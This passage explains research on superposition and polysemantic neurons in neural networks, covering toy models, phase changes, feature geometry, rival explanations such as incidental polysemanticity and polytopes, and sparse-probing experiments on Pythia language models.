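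The smuggling also undermines the ratings. Raters saw only the strongest activations, measured before LayerNorm, where SoLU makes neurons look easiest to interpret. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues said they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things otherwise.

### What the SoLU result counted for

In the paper, Elhage and colleagues admitted that interpretability researchers often treated superposition as the default explanation because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives, despite little evidence for it. They considered their own results moderate evidence. If networks gain by packing extra features into a layer, discouraging packing should hurt performance, and a loophole that allows it again should help. They observed both effects and called this "the first real (albeit circumstantial)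 evidence" for preferring superposition to other explanations.

This is partial evidence that superposition predicted something beyond polysemantic neurons, but the prediction was not specific to superposition. SoLU also weakens features that have their own neurons. If two such features are active together, as in (4, 0, 4, 0), it halves both. That could harm a network without any superposition, and LayerNorm could repair that harm too by rescaling. Elhage and colleagues had added LayerNorm to fix problems with the scale of activations, and only later suspected smuggling. The "left" and "right" neuron is better evidence, because ordinary rescaling doesn't explain why unrelated text appears in the weak activations. But it only shows that a neuron that looks pure can be polysemantic, not that the layer has more features than neurons.

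The result counted against the hope that superposition could be removed easily by changing the activation function. SoLU made some features visible, but the team thought it had probably made others harder to study.

### A model whose features are known

Nobody knows what the features in a trained network are, so nobody can count them and compare the total with the number of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They then looked at how the networks stored the data.

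Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is the value of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity, so the share of inputs on which a feature is active is p = 1 − S. The network has to squeeze the n features into a layer of m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

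The matrix W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is that feature's direction in the small layer. To read feature i back, the network measures how far h lies along the same direction Wᵢ and adds an offset bᵢ, which can be negative. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

summed over inputs and features. The importance Iᵢ says how much an error on feature i costs. A detector for floppy ears, for example, should matter more than most other features to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

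The data reflect three beliefs about real features: most are rarely active, there are more of them than neurons, and some matter more than others. To support the second, Elhage and colleagues point out that large language models contain information about people who are only slightly famous, and presumably about more such people than the models have neurons.

They also trained a version without the ReLU. This linear network always stores the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. The reason is visible in its loss, which up to a constant is

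Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and Elhage and colleagues call this the feature benefit. The second sum, interference, grows whenever two directions overlap. Without a nonlinear function, fitting in an extra feature increases the second sum by at least as much as it reduces the first.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features, one dimension to hold them and offsets of zero, shows what the ReLU changes. The network can point the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and then read feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h).

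If feature 1 has the value 0.7 and feature 2 is inactive, then h = 0.7 and the readings are 0.7 and 0. If only feature 2 is active, with the value 0.7, then h = −0.7 and the readings are 0 and 0.7. Both pairs of readings are exactly right. The readings are wrong only when both features are active. With values of 0.7 and 0.2, h is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0. Each reading is too low by 0.2, the smaller of the two values, so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

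In general, the squared error is twice the square of the smaller value. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6, so the expected error is 1/3 when both features are active. Both are active with probability p², so the overall expected error is p²/3.

The network could instead use the whole dimension for feature 1 and ignore feature 2. The error is then the square of feature 2's value, which averages 1/3 when that feature is active, so the expected error is p/3. Sharing the dimension gives p times this error, which is 1/100 as much if each feature is active on 1% of inputs and the same amount if both are always active.

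This arrangement depends on the ReLU. Without it, the readings would be h and −h, so a value of 0.7 for feature 1 would also register as −0.7 for feature 2. The expected error would be 2p/3, twice the error from dropping a feature, and greater sparsity would not change that ratio. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same case to show that superposition depends on the decoder, the function that reads the features back. As two features in one dimension become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of the variation in both, while a linear decoder can recover at most half.

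Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the offsets, and described the result in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*. His solution includes a third arrangement. When both features are important and often active, the best network gives them nearly the same direction, with weights of about 0.71 each, so both readings equal the average of the two values. Its expected error is p/3 − p²/4.

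| Share of inputs on which each feature is active (p) | Drop one feature | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0333 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.01 | 0.00333 | 0.00003 | 0.00331 |

Opposite directions and the same direction give equal errors at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. (Training can also adjust the length of the weights, which would move this point a little.) As p falls past this point, the best weights therefore jump from roughly (0.71, 0.71) to (1, −1), which explains what Elhage and colleagues call a phase change.

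They looked for such jumps by training ten networks at each of many settings, varying both the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on the setting, the networks ignored that feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were mostly sharp and roughly matched the calculated ones. Some settings near the meeting point of all three regions looked blurry, which McGrath's solution explained.

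The example also shows why it matters whether features occur together. If the two features are never active on the same input, opposite directions give no error, whatever p is. If they are always active together, opposite directions give an error of p/3, the same as dropping a feature, while a shared direction gives an error of only p/12. Olah and colleagues had stated the condition that features not occur together for dogs and cars, and in the toy model it follows from the arithmetic.

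### Pentagons and other shapes

A larger network, with 20 features and 5 dimensions, showed the same trade-off. When features were always active, it learned the linear solution, with the five most important features at right angles to one another. As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share dimensions in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and at high sparsity every feature shared dimensions with others.

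The stages were especially visible with five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network stored two and ignored three. At 80% sparsity it stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. In a pentagon, a fully active feature produces a reading of about −0.81 along the two directions farthest from its own, which the ReLU removes. It also produces a reading of about +0.31 along the two nearest directions, which the ReLU doesn't remove. The trained networks handled this with slightly negative offsets, which cancel small positive readings, and slightly longer weights, which make up for what the offsets subtract.

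In a further experiment, networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions settled into a few regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator counts how many features share its direction. As sparsity varied, the values clustered at particular fractions.

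| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These shapes are known from the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. The toy network solves a similar problem because interference pushes directions apart. Elhage and colleagues said the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought at least part of it was probably specific to their model.

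This geometry depends on the features being alike. When the team made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the pentagon stretched. At about 2.5 times rarer, the network switched to two opposite pairs and stopped representing the fifth feature. Features that occurred together tended to be at right angles. If there was no room for that, they lay side by side, and if there was still less room, the network merged them into one direction, as in the two-feature example. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

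This complicates the test that Olah and colleagues' condition had suggested, because features that often appear together can also overlap in the toy model if the layer is crowded enough. The cat face and cat legs in neuron 4e:55 would fit this case, while the cat and the car fit the case of features that rarely appear together. Predicting which features will overlap therefore requires knowing how crowded the layer is, which researchers are still investigating in real networks.

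Sparsity also limits how many features fit. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but usable capacity is much lower. If each feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues used a bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering mostly-zero lists from few measurements. For the toy model, it implies that the number of dimensions m must be at least proportional to n × p × log(1/p), where n is the number of features and p is the probability that each is active. Ignoring the unknown constant, that allows about 22 features per dimension when p is 0.01 and about 145 when p is 0.001. For a fixed p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, but that proportion rises steeply as features become rarer.

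Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved part of this picture for a closely related model in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube, removed the offsets and let features be negative as well as positive. Without overlap, or without a nonlinear function, the most reconstruction error a network of d dimensions can eliminate is proportional to p × d. With overlap, a cubic function and very rare features, it is proportional to p × d³, which in a layer of ten dimensions is roughly 100 times as much, up to a constant factor. For less sparse features, their upper and lower bounds don't meet, so the exact advantage is still unknown.

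### Neurons that are pure and neurons that are not

None of the networks described so far has a privileged basis in its small layer. Rotating h would give the same results, so it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron in that layer is polysemantic. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the small layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons.

When features were active on at least half of the inputs, each of the five neurons represented one feature. When features were somewhat rarer, each of the three most important had its own neuron, and the next three shared the other two. When features were active on at most 4% of inputs, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs. This is the same kind of code as in the earlier example, where dogs, cars and birds each activate a different pair of four neurons.

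These networks only had to store features and return them, and they learned to avoid the ReLU in the middle where possible. The team therefore set a task that needs the ReLU: computing the absolute value of each feature, which could now be negative. A network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. Given 100 features of varying importance and 40 neurons, networks trained on dense features used only pure neurons. As the features became sparser, more neurons represented several features. Superposition can therefore support some calculation as well as storage, at least for this task.

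At intermediate sparsity, pure and highly polysemantic neurons appeared in the same network, and the pure ones tended to represent the most important features. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and a few others with small weights. Such a neuron would look pure to someone who examined only its strongest activations, as the SoLU raters had.

### Three definitions of a feature

In the toy model, a feature is an entry in the input list. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions but were not satisfied with any of them.

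One definition was that a feature is any function of the input. This is clear but too broad. "Cat" and "car" would be features, but so would "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also considered defining a feature as a property that people can understand. That definition fits the examples that inspired the research, such as curves and dog heads, but it would exclude anything a network had discovered before people did. The paper's example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet recognised.

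When writing, Elhage and colleagues thought of a feature as a property of the input to which any sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. Curve detectors qualify because they keep appearing in vision networks above a certain size. Cat faces and car fronts, which share neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, would qualify if each got its own neuron in a bigger network.

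If a feature is a property that a large enough network would give its own neuron, it is hard to show that a property is not a feature. Suppose a researcher trained a series of ever larger image networks and found one with a neuron that responded only to car fronts. If larger networks kept such a neuron, that would support the idea that car fronts are a feature. But if every network in the series mixed car fronts with something else, someone could still argue that none of them was large enough, and no finite series could rule that out.

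Elhage and colleagues noticed a related difficulty with the definition. In their model, even an arbitrarily large network can keep a large share of its features in superposition, though any particular feature should eventually get its own neuron if some features matter more than others. So the definition relies on the theory to guarantee that these neurons will exist. They said the definition helps with features already seen in their own neurons but not with the much more common features that researchers only suspect or have seen only in superposition. The core claim needs support for these more common features.

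In the SoLU networks, Elhage and colleagues had seen neurons that appeared to split as the networks grew. One small network had a neuron for hexadecimal text (numbers written with the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), and a larger one had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters. If the general neuron disappears in larger networks, then "hexadecimal text" passes the test at one size and fails it at another. The list of features might never settle as networks grow, which would leave no fixed set of units for the claim to be about.

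The definition could be used to protect the core claim, because it lets a researcher count "car front" as a real unit of InceptionV1 by appealing to a larger network that nobody has trained. But it does not make the claim automatically true. Even if large networks had neurons for car fronts, a small one might represent cars in an entirely different way, and the claim about the small network would be false. No result in the paper depended on the definition, because the toy features were given in advance. Elhage and colleagues said that they were not very attached to it and that it was probably important not to settle on one too early. They cited Lakatos's book on the polyhedron formula, which gives good reasons to let a definition develop but also shows how a claim can lose its content as its definitions change.

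### What the toy model takes for granted

The toy model showed that neural networks can noisily represent more features than they have neurons, which was an open question in 2020, and that ordinary training can find such solutions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that if networks could not do this, the superposition hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed". Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced some of the main experiments before publication, although the Redwood team found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. In a later revision of the paper, Elhage and colleagues stressed that superposition is the "ground truth" in the toy model, and more than a convenient interpretation.

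The features in the toy model are the ground truth because Elhage and colleagues built them into the data. They based the model on the assumptions that the world consists of separate, sparse features, that a layer represents them by adding up directions, and that the network's task is to recover them. The paper's tests can therefore show how a network would store features if it had them, but not that language models or image classifiers have features in this sense or represent them as directions. Elhage and colleagues treated both as hypotheses, which they called decomposability and linearity, and said that linear representation was not a trivial claim.

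Elhage and colleagues also considered nonlinear codes, which can store two numbers between 0 and 1 in one dimension without representing either as a direction. A network could round the first number down to one decimal place and use the second to fill in the later digits. The values 0.37 and 0.62 would become 0.362, from which a decoder can recover 0.3 and 0.62. For dense features, even a rough version of this scheme had a smaller error than the best linear compression. Elhage and colleagues doubted that networks use such codes much, because they seem hard to learn, need extra neurons, and have to be undone before the next layer can compute with the values. These arguments are reasonable, but the toy model provides no evidence for them, because its first step is h = Wx and it could not have learned a nonlinear code even if one had been better.

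As for what would show that the model resembles real networks, they wrote that their best validation was whether its predictions agreed with what researchers had observed about polysemanticity. They listed four points of agreement:

- Polysemantic neurons exist.
- Pure and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer.
- InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. Later features are probably more specific and therefore rarer, and the model predicts more sharing when features are rarer.
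- Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic. If that layer detects things like "die" in one particular language, its features would be very sparse.

All four were known before the model existed, so by Lakatos's original standard they give it little support. The last two deserve more weight because they connect polysemanticity to sparsity, which the original hypothesis did not do. But Elhage and colleagues inferred how sparse the features in those layers were from what such layers plausibly do, without measuring it, and a different guess about the features would have produced a different prediction.

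"Toy Models of Superposition" lists as open questions whether there is a statistical test for superposition and whether researchers can estimate how sparse and how important a real network's features are. Nobody had these estimates in 2022. With them, researchers could have used the phase diagram to predict which features in a trained network should share neurons, and then tested those predictions by experiment.

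Elhage and colleagues hoped eventually to show that a model would never behave in certain harmful ways, such as deliberately deceiving people, and thought a complete list of its features would be a powerful tool for this. They called any method that could produce such a list a "solution to superposition". One option was to train networks without superposition, which was easy in the toy models but likely to be expensive in real ones. Another was to search an existing network's activations for the overlapping directions. For a large language model, they expected this to mean breaking down a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons, with no obvious way to know how many features to look for.

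## Rival explanations and the first tests in trained models, 2021 to 2024

Searching a trained network for overlapping directions makes sense only if superposition is the reason its neurons are polysemantic. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the layer with the rotated cat and car directions.

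In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lawrence Chan complained that many people in the field treated polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing. He argued in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had pointed out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that a researcher can show polysemanticity by studying a single neuron, but showing superposition conclusively requires finding more features in a layer than it has neurons.

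### How common the anomaly is

According to Chan, every serious attempt to interpret the neurons of full-sized image or language models has found polysemantic ones. In one large survey, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. Chan reports that only 5,203 of these neurons, or 1.7%, had explanations that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. Raters in the SoLU study had judged a much larger share of ordinary neurons to be interpretable, but they looked only at the strongest activations.

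The remaining 98.3% of neurons are not all polysemantic. An explanation can also fail if GPT-4 described the neuron badly, if the neuron detects one thing that has no short name, or if its activations follow no pattern. The figure shows that a language model's neurons rarely have short descriptions, but not how many mix unrelated features.

Counting a neuron's meanings can also be unreliable, because its apparent meaning can depend on which texts researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a Google language model that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, which they called neurons. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources (Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels) and looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions asked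 what certain songs mean. The top sentences from one Wikipedia set described events and began with a date, and those from the novels had people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

They then asked annotators to look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets came from a neuron or direction and which were random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets annotated | Both annotators found a pattern |
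|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to the shape of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the top sentences for any direction tend to share a topic, as the top images did in the test by Szegedy and colleagues. Each of the four sources also occupies its own region, so the topic changes with the source. Someone who pooled the sources would call neuron 221 polysemantic, with three unrelated meanings, but a random direction could produce a similar list. So a list of unrelated meanings doesn't establish that the network stores several features in a neuron.

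This result applies less directly to the MLP neurons that made polysemanticity a puzzle. BERT's 768 numbers form a layer without a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. MLP layers do have a privileged basis. Bolukbasi and colleagues also did not conclude that every direction is equally meaningless. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word grew steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased in all four sources, which is far more than chance would produce.

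*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a different problem with the count. A neuron that responds to "bank" in passages about rivers and about money may seem to mix two concepts, although it may only detect the word. According to the paper, earlier studies of polysemanticity had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. The paper proposes a measure of this effect for single MLP neurons.

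### Rotation and chance

A neuron may mix unrelated things for reasons other than superposition. The simplest alternative is rotation, as in the cat and car layer, where rotating the axes back would recover every feature. Chan noted that much of the existing research on separating mixed representations deals only with this easier case, because it assumes that a few important properties account for the data. If rotation is the explanation and training leaves features at arbitrary angles, single neurons should pick them out no better than random mixtures of neurons do.

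Two features can also come to share a neuron by accident. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), called this incidental polysemanticity and showed that it can happen even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Their model resembles the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with three changes. The layer has at least as many neurons as there are features, each input contains exactly one feature, and training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

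The penalty makes the neurons compete for each feature. A feature's weights grow if they are above a threshold and shrink if they are below it. The threshold rises as the network represents the feature better, until one neuron is left. This is usually the neuron that started with the largest weight for the feature, and the starting weights are random.

With m neurons, two given features have the same favorite with probability 1/m. Since n features form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, about n²/2m pairs collide. In half of the collisions the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and one of them has to move. In the other half the signs are opposite. One feature then uses the neuron's positive range and the other its negative range, like the two opposite features in the toy model, and nothing drives them apart. The layer should therefore end up with about

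n² / 4m

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 of them in a layer of 256 neurons and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte et al. trained networks across this range, and the counts followed the formula fairly closely. Their later analysis added random noise in the neurons as a second cause.

Chan found something similar in small networks trained to compute absolute values or to detect pairs of active inputs. These tasks can be solved perfectly with pure neurons, but the smaller networks often got stuck in worse solutions, and the wide ones reached zero error with polysemantic neurons. He considered such accidents of training one of the most likely alternatives to superposition.

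The model of Lecomte et al. assumes that no two features occur on the same input. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might separate them. Lecomte et al. thought the assumption fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. But *Zoom In* relied on the same condition to explain why dogs and cars could share neurons. Evidence that features sharing a neuron rarely occur together would therefore fit both explanations. By Lakatos's standard, superposition would gain little from a successful prediction that its rival also makes.

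A second reason for caution is that the middle layer in this model lets activations go negative, which is how two features share one neuron without interfering. Neurons in MLP layers pass on little or nothing below zero, so this form of sharing does not carry over to them directly.

### Related features and mixed computations

Some neurons may look polysemantic because researchers divide the world differently from the network. If two properties nearly always occur together, one neuron may represent a weighted combination of them, as the toy model did when both features were often active. People may not notice the correlation. Chan's examples of what they might miss include traces that cameras and image processing leave in photographs. But he doubted that hidden correlations could explain the clearest cases in language models, where the things a neuron responds to are almost certainly unrelated.

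A feature may also be a combination of others. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect athletes and found separate neurons for particular sports. A researcher who needs five neurons to recognize "athlete" might conclude that the network spreads this feature over five polysemantic neurons, when in fact each neuron responds mostly to one sport and "athlete" is their union. One can test for a union by checking whether only one of the neurons responds to each athlete. This test doesn't work for an intersection, because all the neurons respond at once, as they would if they shared the feature in superposition. For example, a network could recognize a living female soccer player with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer".

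Arithmetic gives another way to mix inputs. The product of two numbers satisfies

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

so for x = 3 and y = 2 it is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A small layer of ReLU neurons can approximate each square by adding up straight pieces. Its neurons then compute functions of x + y or x − y, and someone who varies one input at a time will see a neuron respond whenever x or y is large. Chan trained a network with four neurons to multiply and found this pattern in every run. The layer uses only two directions, x + y and x − y, and they are at right angles, so it has no superposition.

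Chan had some sympathy with the reply that x + y and x − y are the real features, so that each neuron represents a single feature after all. This would protect the claim that features are the units of the network, but only by letting the features be whatever the neurons compute. That is harmless for multiplication, where the formula gives a reason, independent of the network, why x + y and x − y matter, but there is no such formula for a neuron that responds to cats and cars.

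### Codes that are not directions

The rival explanations so far assume the linear representation hypothesis, but others do not. A ReLU network divides activation space into regions with flat boundaries, called polytopes. Within each polytope, the same neurons are on, so the later layers compute a fixed weighted sum plus a constant. Crossing into a neighboring polytope switches some neuron on or off, which changes the sum. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* proposed using polytopes instead of directions as a unit of description.

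The paper's main challenge to the view that features are directions came from an experiment on InceptionV1. The researchers multiplied the activations of one intermediate layer by a constant, which changes the length of the activation vector but not its direction. As the scale changed, the network's label for one image went from "cougar" to "fire screen", and for another from "Shetland sheepdog" to "dishrag". If distance along a direction measures how strongly the network represents a concept, scaling up the activations should instead have strengthened the representation of the cougar.

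A two-class example shows how scaling an activation without changing its direction can change the label. Suppose that, at scale s, the score for "cougar" is s and the score for "fire screen" is ReLU(3s − 4). At s = 1 the scores are 1 and 0. At s = 3 the ReLU neuron has switched on and the scores are 3 and 5, so the label changes from "cougar" to "fire screen". When neurons have offsets, an activation's direction alone does not determine what later layers will do.

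It is less clear how much the experiment counts against the idea that networks use directions on ordinary inputs, because the multiplied activations may be unlike any that occurred in training. Chan also noted that InceptionV1 normalizes its activations by fixed amounts, whereas modern transformers rescale each layer's input according to its size, which would cancel much of the change. He thought networks probably use some nonlinear codes, but that linear ones could account for most of their behavior, since researchers regularly succeed in reading and altering concepts along directions.

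Researchers trained a transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello, then tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear readings failed and nonlinear ones succeeded, a result the researchers confirmed by altering the activations. Neel Nanda, one of Gurnee's co-authors, then showed that a linear reading does work if one asks whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black or white. Gurnee and colleagues took this as evidence that the features-as-directions hypothesis has predictive power. The hypothesis did give researchers a reason to keep looking for a linear description, and there was one. But if Nanda had found nothing, that would not have refuted the hypothesis, because its supporters could have kept looking. The success of a nonlinear probe does not refute it either, because the probe may have computed the property itself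 from simpler features that the network stores linearly.

The most extreme rival explanation Chan describes involves no features. A network can in principle memorize data by packing arbitrary information into the binary digits of a number and extracting the digits it needs. The known constructions require extremely large or small weights, and training probably never finds them. But if a network did use such a dense code, no existing technique could cleanly distinguish it from the other causes of polysemanticity.

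### Sparse probes in language models

Gurnee and colleagues made the most extensive early attempt to find superposition in full language models. They studied seven models from Pythia, a family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI. The smallest has 70 million weights and about 12,000 MLP neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion weights and about 524,000 MLP neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a labeled property of the text from a layer's activations. They allowed each probe to use at most k neurons and varied k from 256 down to 1. A property that a single neuron can predict may have its own dedicated neuron, but if one neuron does poorly and several together do well, the feature may be spread across them. They tested more than 100 properties, including the language of a passage, parts of speech and people's occupations.

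The case for superposition came from 21 compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each, the researchers compared 2,000 passages ending in the compound with 4,000 in which only the first word was the same and 4,000 in which only the second was. Many single neurons distinguished the compound from the other passages almost perfectly. In a much wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". On a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only the top examples would have missed nearly everything else it responded to.

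Three such neurons in one layer all responded to "social security", and all responded to other phrases too, sometimes more strongly. Adding up their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase in the sample. Invented numbers show why a sum can work when no neuron does:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
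| "prime factors" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "living room" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| "credit card" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each neuron responds more to some other phrase than to "social security", but these other phrases differ from neuron to neuron. Gurnee and colleagues distinguished two errors that can occur when features share neurons. A later layer may mistake one feature for another that is absent, or it may misjudge two features that are present together. Networks can easily handle the first error with a threshold, such as 2.5 in the table, but the second is hard to correct. As in the toy model, the second error shrinks faster than the first as features become rarer. Compound words are particularly well suited to sharing neurons because only one phrase can end at a given point in the text, so the second error never happens.

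### What would distinguish superposition from rotation

Gurnee and colleagues called this the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. They knew that the features might only be not aligned with the neurons, and responded by claiming that the neuron axes are special and that there are more features than neurons.

They tested the first claim on the compound words by comparing the 50 best single neurons in a layer with the 50 best of many random mixtures of its neurons. They averaged the mixtures' results over five random draws. Single neurons predicted the compound words better, which they wouldn't have done if training had left the features at arbitrary angles. This is good evidence against plain rotation, at least for these features and layers. It doesn't rule out that features share a few neurons by chance, since that would also favor the neuron axes.

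For the second claim, that models have more features than neurons, they gave an argument but did not count features. Like Elhage and colleagues, they reasoned that a large model probably knows of more people than it has neurons (about 5 million in GPT-3). Most names consist of several tokens, so recognizing one takes a nonlinear step, which must involve the neurons. They considered the claim evidently true. It is plausible, but the argument assumes that each person the model knows of has a separate feature, and their own example of the living female soccer player shows how a few features can combine to describe many people. The experiment found the kind of code that superposition requires, but it covered 21 phrases, while a layer of the Pythia model with one billion weights has 8,192 neurons, so it did not find more features than neurons.

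Further evidence came from the weights. Gurnee and colleagues worked out how an ideal network would detect many phrases with few neurons and concluded that those neurons should have large input weights and large negative offsets. In every Pythia model, the early layers fit this description much better than the later ones, which suggested that superposition is concentrated in roughly the first quarter of the layers. The superposition account had thus correctly predicted something besides polysemanticity. But a neuron that detects only one two-word phrase also needs a negative offset, so that one word alone does not activate it. The pattern may therefore show where a model detects phrases, whether or not those phrases share neurons.

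The models also contained neurons that seemed pure, mostly in the middle layers. One responded to French text, another to code in the programming language Go. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the French neuron at zero in the smallest model, the model's prediction error on French passages rose by 8% on average, and its performance in other contexts hardly changed. In the largest model, the same intervention raised the error by only 0.2%. The mix of pure and polysemantic neurons fits the toy model, but Gurnee and colleagues stressed that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron is pure. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and no random sample can rule out a second meaning that is rare enough.

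They also acknowledged that all seven models came from one family and one training set. A probe, they noted, shows that information is available in the activations but not that the network uses it. When they switched off individual neurons associated with facts about people, such as gender or occupation, the models' ability to state those facts barely changed. They defined a feature as an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognize. This restricts the test to features that someone has thought to label, and Elhage and colleagues had found a similar definition too narrow.

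### Training for pure neurons

Polysemantic neurons might result from too little room, in which case a larger layer should have fewer of them, or from chance, in which case a different training procedure might avoid them. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) tested both ideas. The researchers randomly compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers, with about eight features active at a time. They then trained networks to recover the features through a middle layer of neurons, whose size could vary independently of the rest of the network.

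With 1,024 neurons for 512 features, the networks all reached the same error but contained very different numbers of pure neurons. The networks differed mainly in learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes at each step. In the network with the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one pure neuron each, five had two, and the other four each had a neuron that was nearly pure. Starting the neurons with negative offsets reliably produced such solutions, because pure neurons tended to have negative offsets and polysemantic neurons small positive ones.

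These networks had enough neurons for every feature, yet many of those neurons were polysemantic, which superposition in the middle layer does not explain. On a second task, computing absolute values, the networks with more neurons that responded to a single feature had lower errors. Polysemantic neurons were therefore a flaw that training had failed to remove, which supports the accidental account. Even the purest networks kept about 64 neurons that responded to most of the features at once, which neither explanation fits well. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons mainly adjusted how confident the network was in its output.

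Getting neurons that each responded to a single feature required many more neurons. The successful networks had 16 neurons for each number in their input, while each layer of the smallest Pythia model has four for each dimension it reads from. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the added computation by making the network sparse, but the error rose considerably. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and if they greatly outnumber the neurons, giving each its own neuron would require layers many times larger. After the SoLU experiment and their own results, Gurnee and colleagues expected that attempts to remove superposition would either hide it or produce uncompetitive models.

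### What had been excluded by 2024

The Pythia experiments made plain rotation an unlikely explanation for polysemantic neurons in early layers. They also weakened the suggestion that polysemanticity is only a matter of hidden correlations or poor labels, since no one has proposed a property that "prime factors" shares with "International Coven". Nonlinear codes remained possible, but without an example in a language model that clearly required one. (Later work on features that occupy several dimensions reopened part of this question.)

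Chance remained a serious rival explanation for polysemanticity. The experiments on language models did not test it, and it predicts much of what superposition predicts, including neurons with several unrelated meanings and features that share a neuron only if they rarely occur together. Both explanations may also be true. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which explains polysemanticity by how a network divides limited capacity among its features, mentions in passing that there are other causes.

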